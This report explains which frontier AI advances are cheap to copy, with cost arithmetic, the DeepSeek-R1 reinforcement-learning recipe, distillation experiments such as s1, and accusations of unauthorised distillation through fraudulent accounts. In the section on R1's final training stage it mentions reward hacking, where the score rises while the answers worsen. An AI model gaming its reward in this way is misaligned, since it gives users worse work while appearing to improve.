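# Which frontier AI advances are cheap to copy and which need matching compute

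## What it means to copy an AI advance

Copying an AI advance means achieving in one's own models roughly the improvement that another laboratory has already shown. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, come from a fairly small number of laboratories. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Smaller laboratories sometimes reach a similar result a few months later for far less. The cost of copying varies enormously between advances, and the available figures are hard to compare because they count different things.

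### From compute to a working model

Compute is the calculating work that goes into training or running a model. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Large language models take something like 10^24 FLOP or more to train. Companies pay for this work by the chip-hour, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert the one into the other like this:

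cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a real training run achieves. The H800, an Nvidia chip, has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation it does about 9 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^24 FLOP needs 1.1 million chip-hours, or about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15% to 35% in the early stages of training and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. With those ranges, the same run could cost from about $1.2 million to $5.6 million, even if everyone agrees on which costs to include.

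All this work produces a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters, which set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training consists of adjusting them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The result is the base model, which holds a great deal of general knowledge but has had no further training to make it a useful assistant. Post-training covers the rest of the training. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and it uses compute every time.

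*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how training time divides between pretraining and post-training. A team led from the Allen Institute for AI trained a model with 32 billion weights on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), with two short follow-up stages, took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. In other models the split is far more lopsided. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining and 5,000 of post-training. The balance has been shifting since then, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing part of recent improvement to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use.

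Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models and train them further, usually without seeing the data or method that produced them. Olmo 3 is a rarer, fully open model, whose developers also released the training data, code and intermediate versions. An open-weight release doesn't always include the base model. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba released only the finished version of its 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, so a rival who wants an untouched base model of that size has to look elsewhere.

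### What a rival may obtain

The least a rival can learn about an advance is that it works. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute behind AI, compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and put great effort into it. Its example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which won a competition in 2020 when outsiders knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on the competition's accuracy measure against AlphaFold 2's 90%. So a rival can get close with only a rough idea of the method, but it still has to find the working details by experiment and supply the data, chips and engineers.

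Ideas differ in how easily outsiders can spot them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study of how laboratories could protect their methods, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone can notice that a model reasons at length before it answers, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. They also found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is to steal. For example, the attention mechanism, which is central to today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

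A full recipe includes the steps, settings and data mix as well as the idea, and may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen recipe is useful only to an actor with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out, though an actor without them could still sell it. Even an actor with those resources may need to adjust the recipe. When Ettinger and colleagues post-trained their own model with their own recipe, they tested four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. They explain that the theory of post-training, especially RL, is too limited to predict the best settings for a given base model. A copier with a different base model should expect to run similar tests.

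Anyone who can use a model can also collect its answers and train another model on them, a practice called distillation. The copier still needs a model worth training, and the owner of the stronger model can keep its best versions private or sell them only to selected customers. Distillation also doesn't seem to fully replace reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from its own trial and error. Epoch AI, following the researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that reasoning well across many kinds of task typically takes large-scale RL.

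A model's weights are in one sense the most complete thing to obtain, because the holder can immediately run and adapt the model with little more than chips for inference. The weights also reveal some of the methods behind the model, but they don't give the holder the means to build its successor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some recipes strategically more valuable than any single model, since a recipe can improve every later generation.

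Finally, a rival can hire the people who did the work. Much of the know-how exists only in their heads, presumably including what failed. New staff don't bring chips or a trained model, however. Epoch AI notes that researchers have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral, while many more have left universities with little compute for companies with plenty.

### Three costs

Public debate about cheap AI tends to confuse three costs. The cost of the final training run covers only the run that turns what a laboratory already had into the new model. The pipeline cost adds everything the new model was built on, especially the pretraining of its base model. The discovery cost covers the work of finding out what to do, including small-scale trial runs, dead ends and unreleased models.

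Suppose a lab finds that an extra round of RL makes its model much better at mathematics, and a rival then does the same, starting from an open-weight base model.

| | First laboratory | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Final RL run | $1 million | $1 million |
| Base model | $50 million | free download |
| Experiments, including failures | $200 million | $4 million |
| Total | $251 million | $5 million |

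$1 million, $51 million, and $251 million are all correct figures for the cost of the advance, depending on which costs are counted. Saying that the rival copied a $251 million advance for $1 million compares the largest figure for one company with the smallest for the other. The rival does save money, but most of the saving comes from knowing which experiments to skip, and the rest from using a base model that somebody else paid for.

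Suppose instead that the improvement comes simply from a much larger pretraining run, which costs $500 million after $100 million of experiments. Full disclosure would save the rival at most the $100 million, and it would still have to spend $500 million on the run.

Two published figures illustrate why the middle and bottom rows matter. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a total of $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. This is a pipeline cost because it covers both pretraining and post-training, but DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments", tests that remove or change one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Olmo 3's figure of $2.75 million (56 days on 1,024 chips, also at $2 an hour) has the same limit. The team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer before applying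 it to the large one, and the figure covers only the work on the large model.

Discovery costs rarely become public. Denain and Wu estimated them for three companies by comparing what each spent on compute for research and development with what its released models took to train, pretraining included:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share that went to training released models |
|---|---|---|
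| OpenAI (2024) | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. Of that spending, 77% to 90% paid for experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that stayed in-house. The sums are small by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds in 2026.

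If copiers can skip much of the searching, they should spend a larger share of their compute on training the models they release. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not really. The MiniMax figure is shaky, because a single video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated training cost, and excluding that model's family lowers the share of compute spent on training to about 12%. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Still, both companies were well behind the frontier and spent most of their research compute on something other than training released models, so followers evidently still need to run experiments.

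### Compute-equivalent gain

Comparing advances of different kinds takes a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG: the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match what an improvement achieves without it. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, write it as

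CEG = C_b ÷ C_e

where C_b is the compute that the baseline method needs to reach a given result and C_e is the compute that the more efficient method needs for the same result. If the old method takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP to reach some score and the new one takes 2 × 10^23, the gain is 3. A gain of 1 means no difference, and below 1 the new method is worse.

Researchers can often establish only a lower bound on the gain. One case that Davidson and colleagues examined was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that was trained further to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, though GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and, by their estimate, used 20 times the training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20, and the extra training used about 0.1% as much compute as the original pretraining.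 Most of the improvements in their survey had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the pretraining compute.

A gain of 20 on arithmetic from using a calculator doesn't make a model as good overall as one with 20 times the compute, because more pretraining helps with nearly everything. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which learned from human examples and preferences, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. The measure also leaves out the cost of running the model, and some of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed make each answer about 100 times more expensive to produce. They also calculated each gain only at the scale where its inventors had tested it, although they knew that some techniques help large models more than small ones.

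### Advances that need scale

That last point is the basis of a distinction by Sanderson and colleagues. They compare a new method with its predecessor twice, at a baseline level of compute and at a higher one, and sort it by the pattern:

| | Existing method | New method, compute-independent | New method, compute-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline compute | Slow | Faster | Benefit unrealised |
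| Increased compute | Slow | Faster | Very fast |

A compute-independent advance gives about the same compute-equivalent gain on small and large models, say 1.5 on both. A compute-dependent one might give 0.7 on a small model and 8 on a large one (these numbers are invented). A laboratory with few chips that tried the compute-dependent method would see its model get worse and would sensibly drop it. If a richer laboratory then published the method, the smaller one would learn that it helps large models but would still lack the compute to benefit from it.

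The label depends on where the largest benefits appear, not on where somebody first had the idea, which may well have been in a small experiment. There is no single threshold between low and high compute, and Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an account of the same project by one of its members, stresses that compute-dependence comes in degrees. The team tested the scheme only on small models and classified only methods that change pretraining, leaving out reinforcement learning (RL) and techniques that work at the time of use. Whether an RL advance needs scale therefore has to be established case by case.

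Open-weight base models also affect how much compute a copier needs. Davidson and colleagues observe that many post-training techniques start to work only once the model is large enough. Such a technique depends on the compute used in pretraining, but a copier who downloads a strong base model doesn't have to supply that compute. If nobody had released the base model, the same copier couldn't use the technique. For each advance, it therefore matters which part can be copied from the idea alone and which part the copier must already own or be able to buy.

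## How DeepSeek-R1 reproduced o1 by reinforcement learning on an existing model

The best-known cheap copy of an AI advance is DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 about four months after o1 appeared. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate working, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 and its early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME, a hard high school mathematics contest. OpenAI disclosed little about its method beyond saying that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its reasoning trace productively. It also hid the traces from users, as the education company DeepLearning.AI observed in *OpenAI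 Forges Chains of Thought*, so rivals couldn't simply collect them as training examples. But rivals knew that the result was possible and roughly what kind of training had produced it.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with its weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that set out the method. Its researchers compared the two models on a range of tests, including these:

| Test | o1 | R1 |
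|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (recall of facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 was about level with o1 in mathematics and contest programming and clearly behind in factual knowledge. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. On the 2025 edition of the AIME, whose questions came out after R1's training, R1 solved 11.3 of 15 problems on average and o1 solved 12.0. Epoch AI counted 11 tests with scores for both models, and o1 scored higher on six. Epoch AI expected o1 to be slightly better overall because laboratories tend to publish the comparisons that suit them.

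The four months between o1-preview and R1 are less surprising because DeepSeek had started earlier. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a small mathematics model, introduced the algorithm behind R1 seven months before o1-preview. DeepSeek's researchers also say they tried the R1 method on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model from August 2024, before o1 launched, though their wording could mean only that the Alibaba model came before o1. Alibaba's Qwen team released its own reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November 2024. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published Kimi k1.5, also trained by RL, in the same month as R1.

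Several groups evidently had similar ideas at about the same time. But QwQ, Kimi k1.5 and R1 all came after o1, so we can't infer from the dates how much any of these groups would have spent on the approach without OpenAI's result. According to Epoch AI, earlier attempts to improve reasoning, such as searching through a tree of possible next steps, had brought only modest gains. DeepSeek also tried tree search, as well as training a second model to grade individual reasoning steps, but neither worked well enough at scale to keep.

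### The training loop

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, a model that went through RL and no other post-training. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model DeepSeek had finished shortly before. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats a short cycle:

1. Draw 32 questions with checkable answers. DeepSeek's collection included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically.
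2. Have the model write 16 answers to each question, with its reasoning first and the final answer after it.
3. Score every answer by a fixed rule. A program compares the final result with the known solution, or runs the model's code on test cases. There is also a reward for keeping the reasoning and the answer in the right places, but none for the quality of the reasoning itself.
4. Turn each score into an advantage, a number for how much better or worse the answer did than the other 15 answers to the same question.
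5. Adjust the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely.

The advantage of answer i in the fourth step is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

where r_i is the score of that answer. Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are right, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 15 answers were right, each of them would get only +0.26 and the single wrong one −3.87. The model therefore gets the strongest push towards answers that are right where its other attempts mostly fail.

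For the fifth step, let ρ_i be the probability of answer i under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. Training increases the average of

min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D

The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so once an answer has become much more or much less likely than before, moving its probability further in the same direction does not increase the objective. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β (0.001 for R1-Zero) sets how heavily that drift is penalized. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

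DeepSeek later trained R1 with ε set to 10, though values around 0.2 are usual. Its researchers found that a lower ε cut off the learning signal for many tokens and that a higher one could make training unstable. A rival without the paper would have had to find this value by trial and error.

GRPO was more a way to save computing resources than a breakthrough. The usual algorithm at the time, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the eventual score from a half-finished answer. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, so it doesn't need the second model. In DeepSeek's own test on a 16-billion-weight model, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO but came close after careful tuning. A laboratory with plenty of chips could probably have built something like R1 without GRPO.

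When all 16 answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them because no answer scores better than another. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant of GRPO that drops such groups from training. The problem gets worse with a weak starting model. If a model answers a question correctly 15% of the time, about 93% of groups contain at least one right answer. If it answers correctly 1% of the time, only 15% do, and most of the computing time goes to groups in which every answer is wrong. This is the main technical reason why the method works better for developers who already have a good base model.

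DeepSeek trained its existing model, V3-Base, with reinforcement learning for 10,400 steps, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reasoning traces also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although DeepSeek had not given the model examples of self-correction to imitate at this stage. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped.

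### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero would have made a poor product. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, its traces were hard to read, and it scored 46.6% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, against 86.1% for the ordinary V3 chat model. DeepSeek turned it into R1 in four further stages:

1. Cold start. R1-Zero wrote solutions to thousands of questions, and DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones. Human annotators and a language model rewrote them in a more conversational style, and DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the result.
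2. First RL stage. DeepSeek ran the same loop again with an extra reward for reasoning in a single language.
3. Second fine-tuning. The improved model wrote about 600,000 correct reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, partly from V3's own post-training, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on the mixture.
4. Second RL stage. This took 1,700 steps and covered general requests as well as reasoning. In the last 400 steps, reward models, which are separate models trained to rate helpfulness and safety, scored the general answers. DeepSeek kept this part short because longer training led to reward hacking, in which the score goes up while the answers get worse.

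| | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first RL stage | After second fine-tuning | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| ArenaHard (preferred answers) | 53.6% | 77.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

R1-Zero had already made nearly all of the gain on the AIME. The cold start lost much of it, and the later stages recovered it while improving programming, instruction-following and general helpfulness. Those later stages relied heavily on what DeepSeek had built for V3, including its fine-tuning examples and its procedure for training reward models. A lab copying the work without an ordinary post-training pipeline could have made something like R1-Zero but would have struggled to make R1.

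### What the training cost

DeepSeek published no cost for R1 until September 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature*. Its supplement lists the chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and prices them at $2 each:

| Part of the work | Chips × hours | Chip-hours | Cost |
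|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 × 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Some secondary accounts, including BestHub's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train*, give 648 chips instead of 512, which would make the cost about $370,000. DeepSeek wrote the number as 64*8, and the asterisk presumably got lost in copying.

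Epoch AI had published an estimate of about $1 million soon after R1's release. Its researcher Ege Erdil worked out the compute for R1-Zero by multiplying everything that the training loop has to process:

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion weights × 8 FLOP ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. DeepSeek's first paper didn't state how many questions each training step used or how many answers were generated per question, so Erdil took 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question from the company's earlier work and called this the biggest uncertainty in his calculation. The true numbers were 32 and 16, which gives 512 answers per step instead of 65,536.

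Erdil's estimate of R1-Zero's cost assumed 128 times too many answers per step, but it was only about five times too high because he also overestimated how efficiently the chips worked. He assumed that they would reach about 23% of their theoretical speed, as in V3's pretraining, and thought 5% unrealistically low. If his average answer length of 4,000 tokens is right, 10,400 steps of 512 answers needed only about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The 101,000 chip-hours used could have delivered 60 to 90 times that, so the chips ran at between 1% and 2% of their theoretical speed. This is a rough inference from the published settings, but it suggests that generating long answers and waiting for the longest to finish wastes a lot of capacity. A follower with worse software could easily have paid several times as much for the same training.

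The $294,000 is the cost of R1's final run. It comes on top of roughly $5.6 million for V3's final run, so the RL and everything after it added about 5%, for a total of about $5.9 million. That total excludes the research behind both models. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. For R1, the known omissions include trials on a 30-billion-weight model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips, and failed attempts with tree search and smaller models, and DeepSeek has not given a cost for any of them.

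DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, against $60 for o1, which made R1 look even cheaper to develop. Erdil attributed most of that gap to OpenAI's profit margin, so the price difference is weak evidence of what either company spent on training.

### What the advance was worth

OpenAI never published the training cost of o1, but Epoch AI estimated its compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. Epoch fitted a curve to the pretraining compute and test scores of OpenAI's models, used it to estimate the pretraining compute that would match o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The ratio was about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Across several tests and pairs of models, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

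The figure of 9 is uncertain. The curve rests on few models, and outsiders can only guess which base model lies behind a given reasoning model. Reasoning models also use far more compute for each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended reasoning as without it. Epoch AI estimated from the Claude models that the training and the longer answers contributed about equally to the gain. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement, and the largest gains came in subjects such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The figure could also be too low, because the method ignores other improvements in training between one model and the next.

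Even so, the gain was large for its price. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's early reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors. Epoch AI had too few data points to estimate the gain for DeepSeek. If the factor of 9 also applied to DeepSeek, matching R1 by pretraining alone would have required a run costing about $50 million, compared with $294,000 for reinforcement learning.

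### How much the base model did

DeepSeek's first experiments failed. It tried RL on a 7-billion-weight model and a 16-billion-weight one, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. As their answers got longer, the models tended to repeat themselves instead of reasoning better. Clear gains came only when the team moved to models of 32, 230 and 671 billion weights. It also ran the method on two of Alibaba's Qwen models, which makes a rough comparison possible:

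| Starting model | Weights | AIME 2024 after about 10,000 RL steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 7 billion | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 32 billion | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 671 billion | 77.9% |

The runs differed in more than size, since the smallest model specialised in mathematics. That may be why it improved at all when DeepSeek's other 7-billion-weight model did not (a version of that other model with ordinary post-training scored 7.9%). Still, roughly the same recipe and number of steps gave very different results. The 32-billion-weight model ended up about level with QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 50.0%, and far below o1. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the base model. Erdil went further, saying that most of the difficulty is having a good, cheap and fast base model.

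Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published one of the cheapest replications, TinyZero, within days of R1's release. It applied the R1-Zero method to small Qwen base models. The main task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model with 3 billion weights learned to try combinations, check them and start again when they failed, and the team put the cost at under $30. A model with 0.5 billion weights did not learn to reason.

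TinyZero showed that the reinforcement learning loop works and that a student can run it, but it didn't produce a general reasoning model. The team's two tasks were multiplication and Countdown, which has very simple rules and answers that a program can check instantly. The $30 covers only the final run, and Alibaba had already paid for the base model.

Larger replications are stronger evidence. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, judged from other laboratories' attempts that pure RL is enough to reach very high performance. This matters because some at OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, which DeepSeek denied. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told the same reporter that almost all work in 2025 on RL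 for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still uses R1's RL algorithm with rule-based scoring, to train models that use tools for mathematics.

Reasoning was therefore cheap to copy for a company in DeepSeek's position. DeepSeek already had a strong base model, a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, experience with RL and working post-training software, and the added training used a quarter of that cluster for less than two weeks. In September 2024, a company with the same idea but no such base model would have had to train one or find an open-weight model of similar quality. Llama 3 70B, one of the best-known open-weight models, had taken about twice as much compute to train as V3 and scored well below it.

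DeepSeek released the weights of its base model, V3, in December 2024 and those of R1 and R1-Zero the following January, so later copiers could skip both the pretraining and the first 101,000 chip-hours of RL. They still needed many chips. DeepSeek's instructions for running R1 are written for 16 H800s, and the training runs used 512. DeepSeek also released code for running the model, but copiers had to write or find their own training software.

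The low cost also depended on the kind of task. Checking a numerical answer against the solution takes almost no time, but testing a change to a large program can be slow, and the chips may sit idle during the test. DeepSeek gave this as its reason for not applying RL to software engineering on a large scale. R1 doubled V3's score on the AIME, but on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, it scored 49.2% to V3's 42.0%.

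## Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers

A company that wants a reasoning model can skip most of the reinforcement learning (RL) used to train R1 by distilling a model already trained with RL. In distillation, a student model learns from answers written by a teacher model. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 are about companies that allegedly distilled a competitor's model without permission.

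### Why examples teach faster than trial and error

A student learns from a teacher's answer much as a base model learns from web pages. It predicts each token from the ones before it, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's actual token more likely. Training lowers

loss = −(1 ÷ T) × sum over t of log p(token t | question, tokens 1 to t − 1)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If the answer is 4,000 tokens long, the student gets 4,000 small corrections. In RL it writes the 4,000 tokens itself and gets one score for the whole answer, with no indication of which step went wrong.

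Distillation saves the most compute on hard questions. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time needs about 100 attempts to produce one correct solution, or 400,000 tokens at 4,000 tokens per attempt. A teacher that can already solve the problem may need only one attempt. The teacher's owner has already paid for the search, so the student can learn from a solution it would rarely have found alone.

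The student's developer also avoids generating those answers on its own chips. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 mathematics contests. At that length, 800,000 answers come to about 7 billion tokens, which would cost about $15,000 at the $2.20 per million tokens that DeepSeek charged. Training a student with 32 billion weights on them once, at about 6 FLOP per weight per token, takes 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or about $3,000 of H800 time at 25% utilisation. The assumed answer length is probably too high, since contest problems need unusually long reasoning, but the total cost is small even at that length.

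Developers can also use the answers more than once. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that companies short of chips like being able to reuse the results of one expensive query, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The same article describes a November 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

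### Two routes to the same model

DeepSeek compared the two methods directly on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights. Alongside its RL run on the base model, it fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on 800,000 examples written with R1, with no RL at all:

| Test | RL from scratch | Fine-tuned on R1's examples | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
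| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled model did better on every test. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by large-scale RL need enormous computing power and may still perform worse than distilled ones. But distillation requires a strong teacher model, and the comparison leaves out the resources used to make R1.

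DeepSeek trained six students on the same examples. On the AIME, the Qwen students scored 28.9% with 1.5 billion weights, 55.5% with 7 billion, 69.7% with 14 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion. A student built on Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights scored 70.0%, slightly less than the 32-billion-weight Qwen student, so the quality of a student's earlier training probably matters as well as its size.

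The smallest student beat OpenAI's GPT-4o (9.3%) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (16.0%) on the AIME, although both are much larger. On GPQA it scored 33.8%, below GPT-4o's 49.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 65.0%. Training on reasoning traces seems to transfer a way of working through mathematics much more easily than knowledge of biology, physics and chemistry.

### What a thousand examples can do

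In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of examples that would produce a good reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They then removed faulty examples and every question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could solve. This left 24,496 questions, from which they chose 1,000 across 50 fields, favouring those with long traces.

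Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $14. The team also tried budget forcing, which makes the model reason for longer by replacing its end-of-reasoning marker with the word "Wait".

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
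| After fine-tuning (s1) | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

Fine-tuning alone added seven correct answers on the AIME, which has only 30 problems. Budget forcing added two, and its benefit levelled off after the model had continued about six times. s1 beat o1-preview in mathematics but remained well behind it in science.

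The model can't have learned much mathematics in seven chip-hours. It already solved 84% of MATH-500, and the team graded only 53.6% of the teacher's answers in the training set as correct. Presumably the model mostly learned to reason at length and check itself, using knowledge from pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), from the same project, concludes that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained weights. The $14 therefore covers only the last step, and excludes Alibaba's pretraining, Google's work on the teacher, the 59,000 traces and the experiments on how to choose among them. Those experiments mattered, because 1,000 examples picked at random gave AIME scores around 30% lower than the best 1,000, and training on all 59,000 gave no substantial gain over the best 1,000.

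The team later made an improved version, s1.1. As *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes, it replaced Gemini's traces with traces from R1. Changing teachers is easy for a copier who has already collected good questions. Muennighoff and colleagues also listed results for other students with 32 billion weights, which can be set beside their teachers' scores on the same test:

| Student | Teacher | Examples | Student's AIME 2024 score | Teacher's score |
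|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| s1 with budget forcing | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 79.8% |

All four students scored below their teachers, though s1 was only one problem short. With R1 as the teacher, training on 47 times as many examples raised the score by about nine points. Muennighoff and colleagues consider it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match the result from 800,000.

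### The accusations

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its models, and that it had investigated DeepSeek and other companies (Engadget, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). In February 2026, OpenAI took the complaint to the US House committee on China, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

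The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. It said it had identified the companies from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms.

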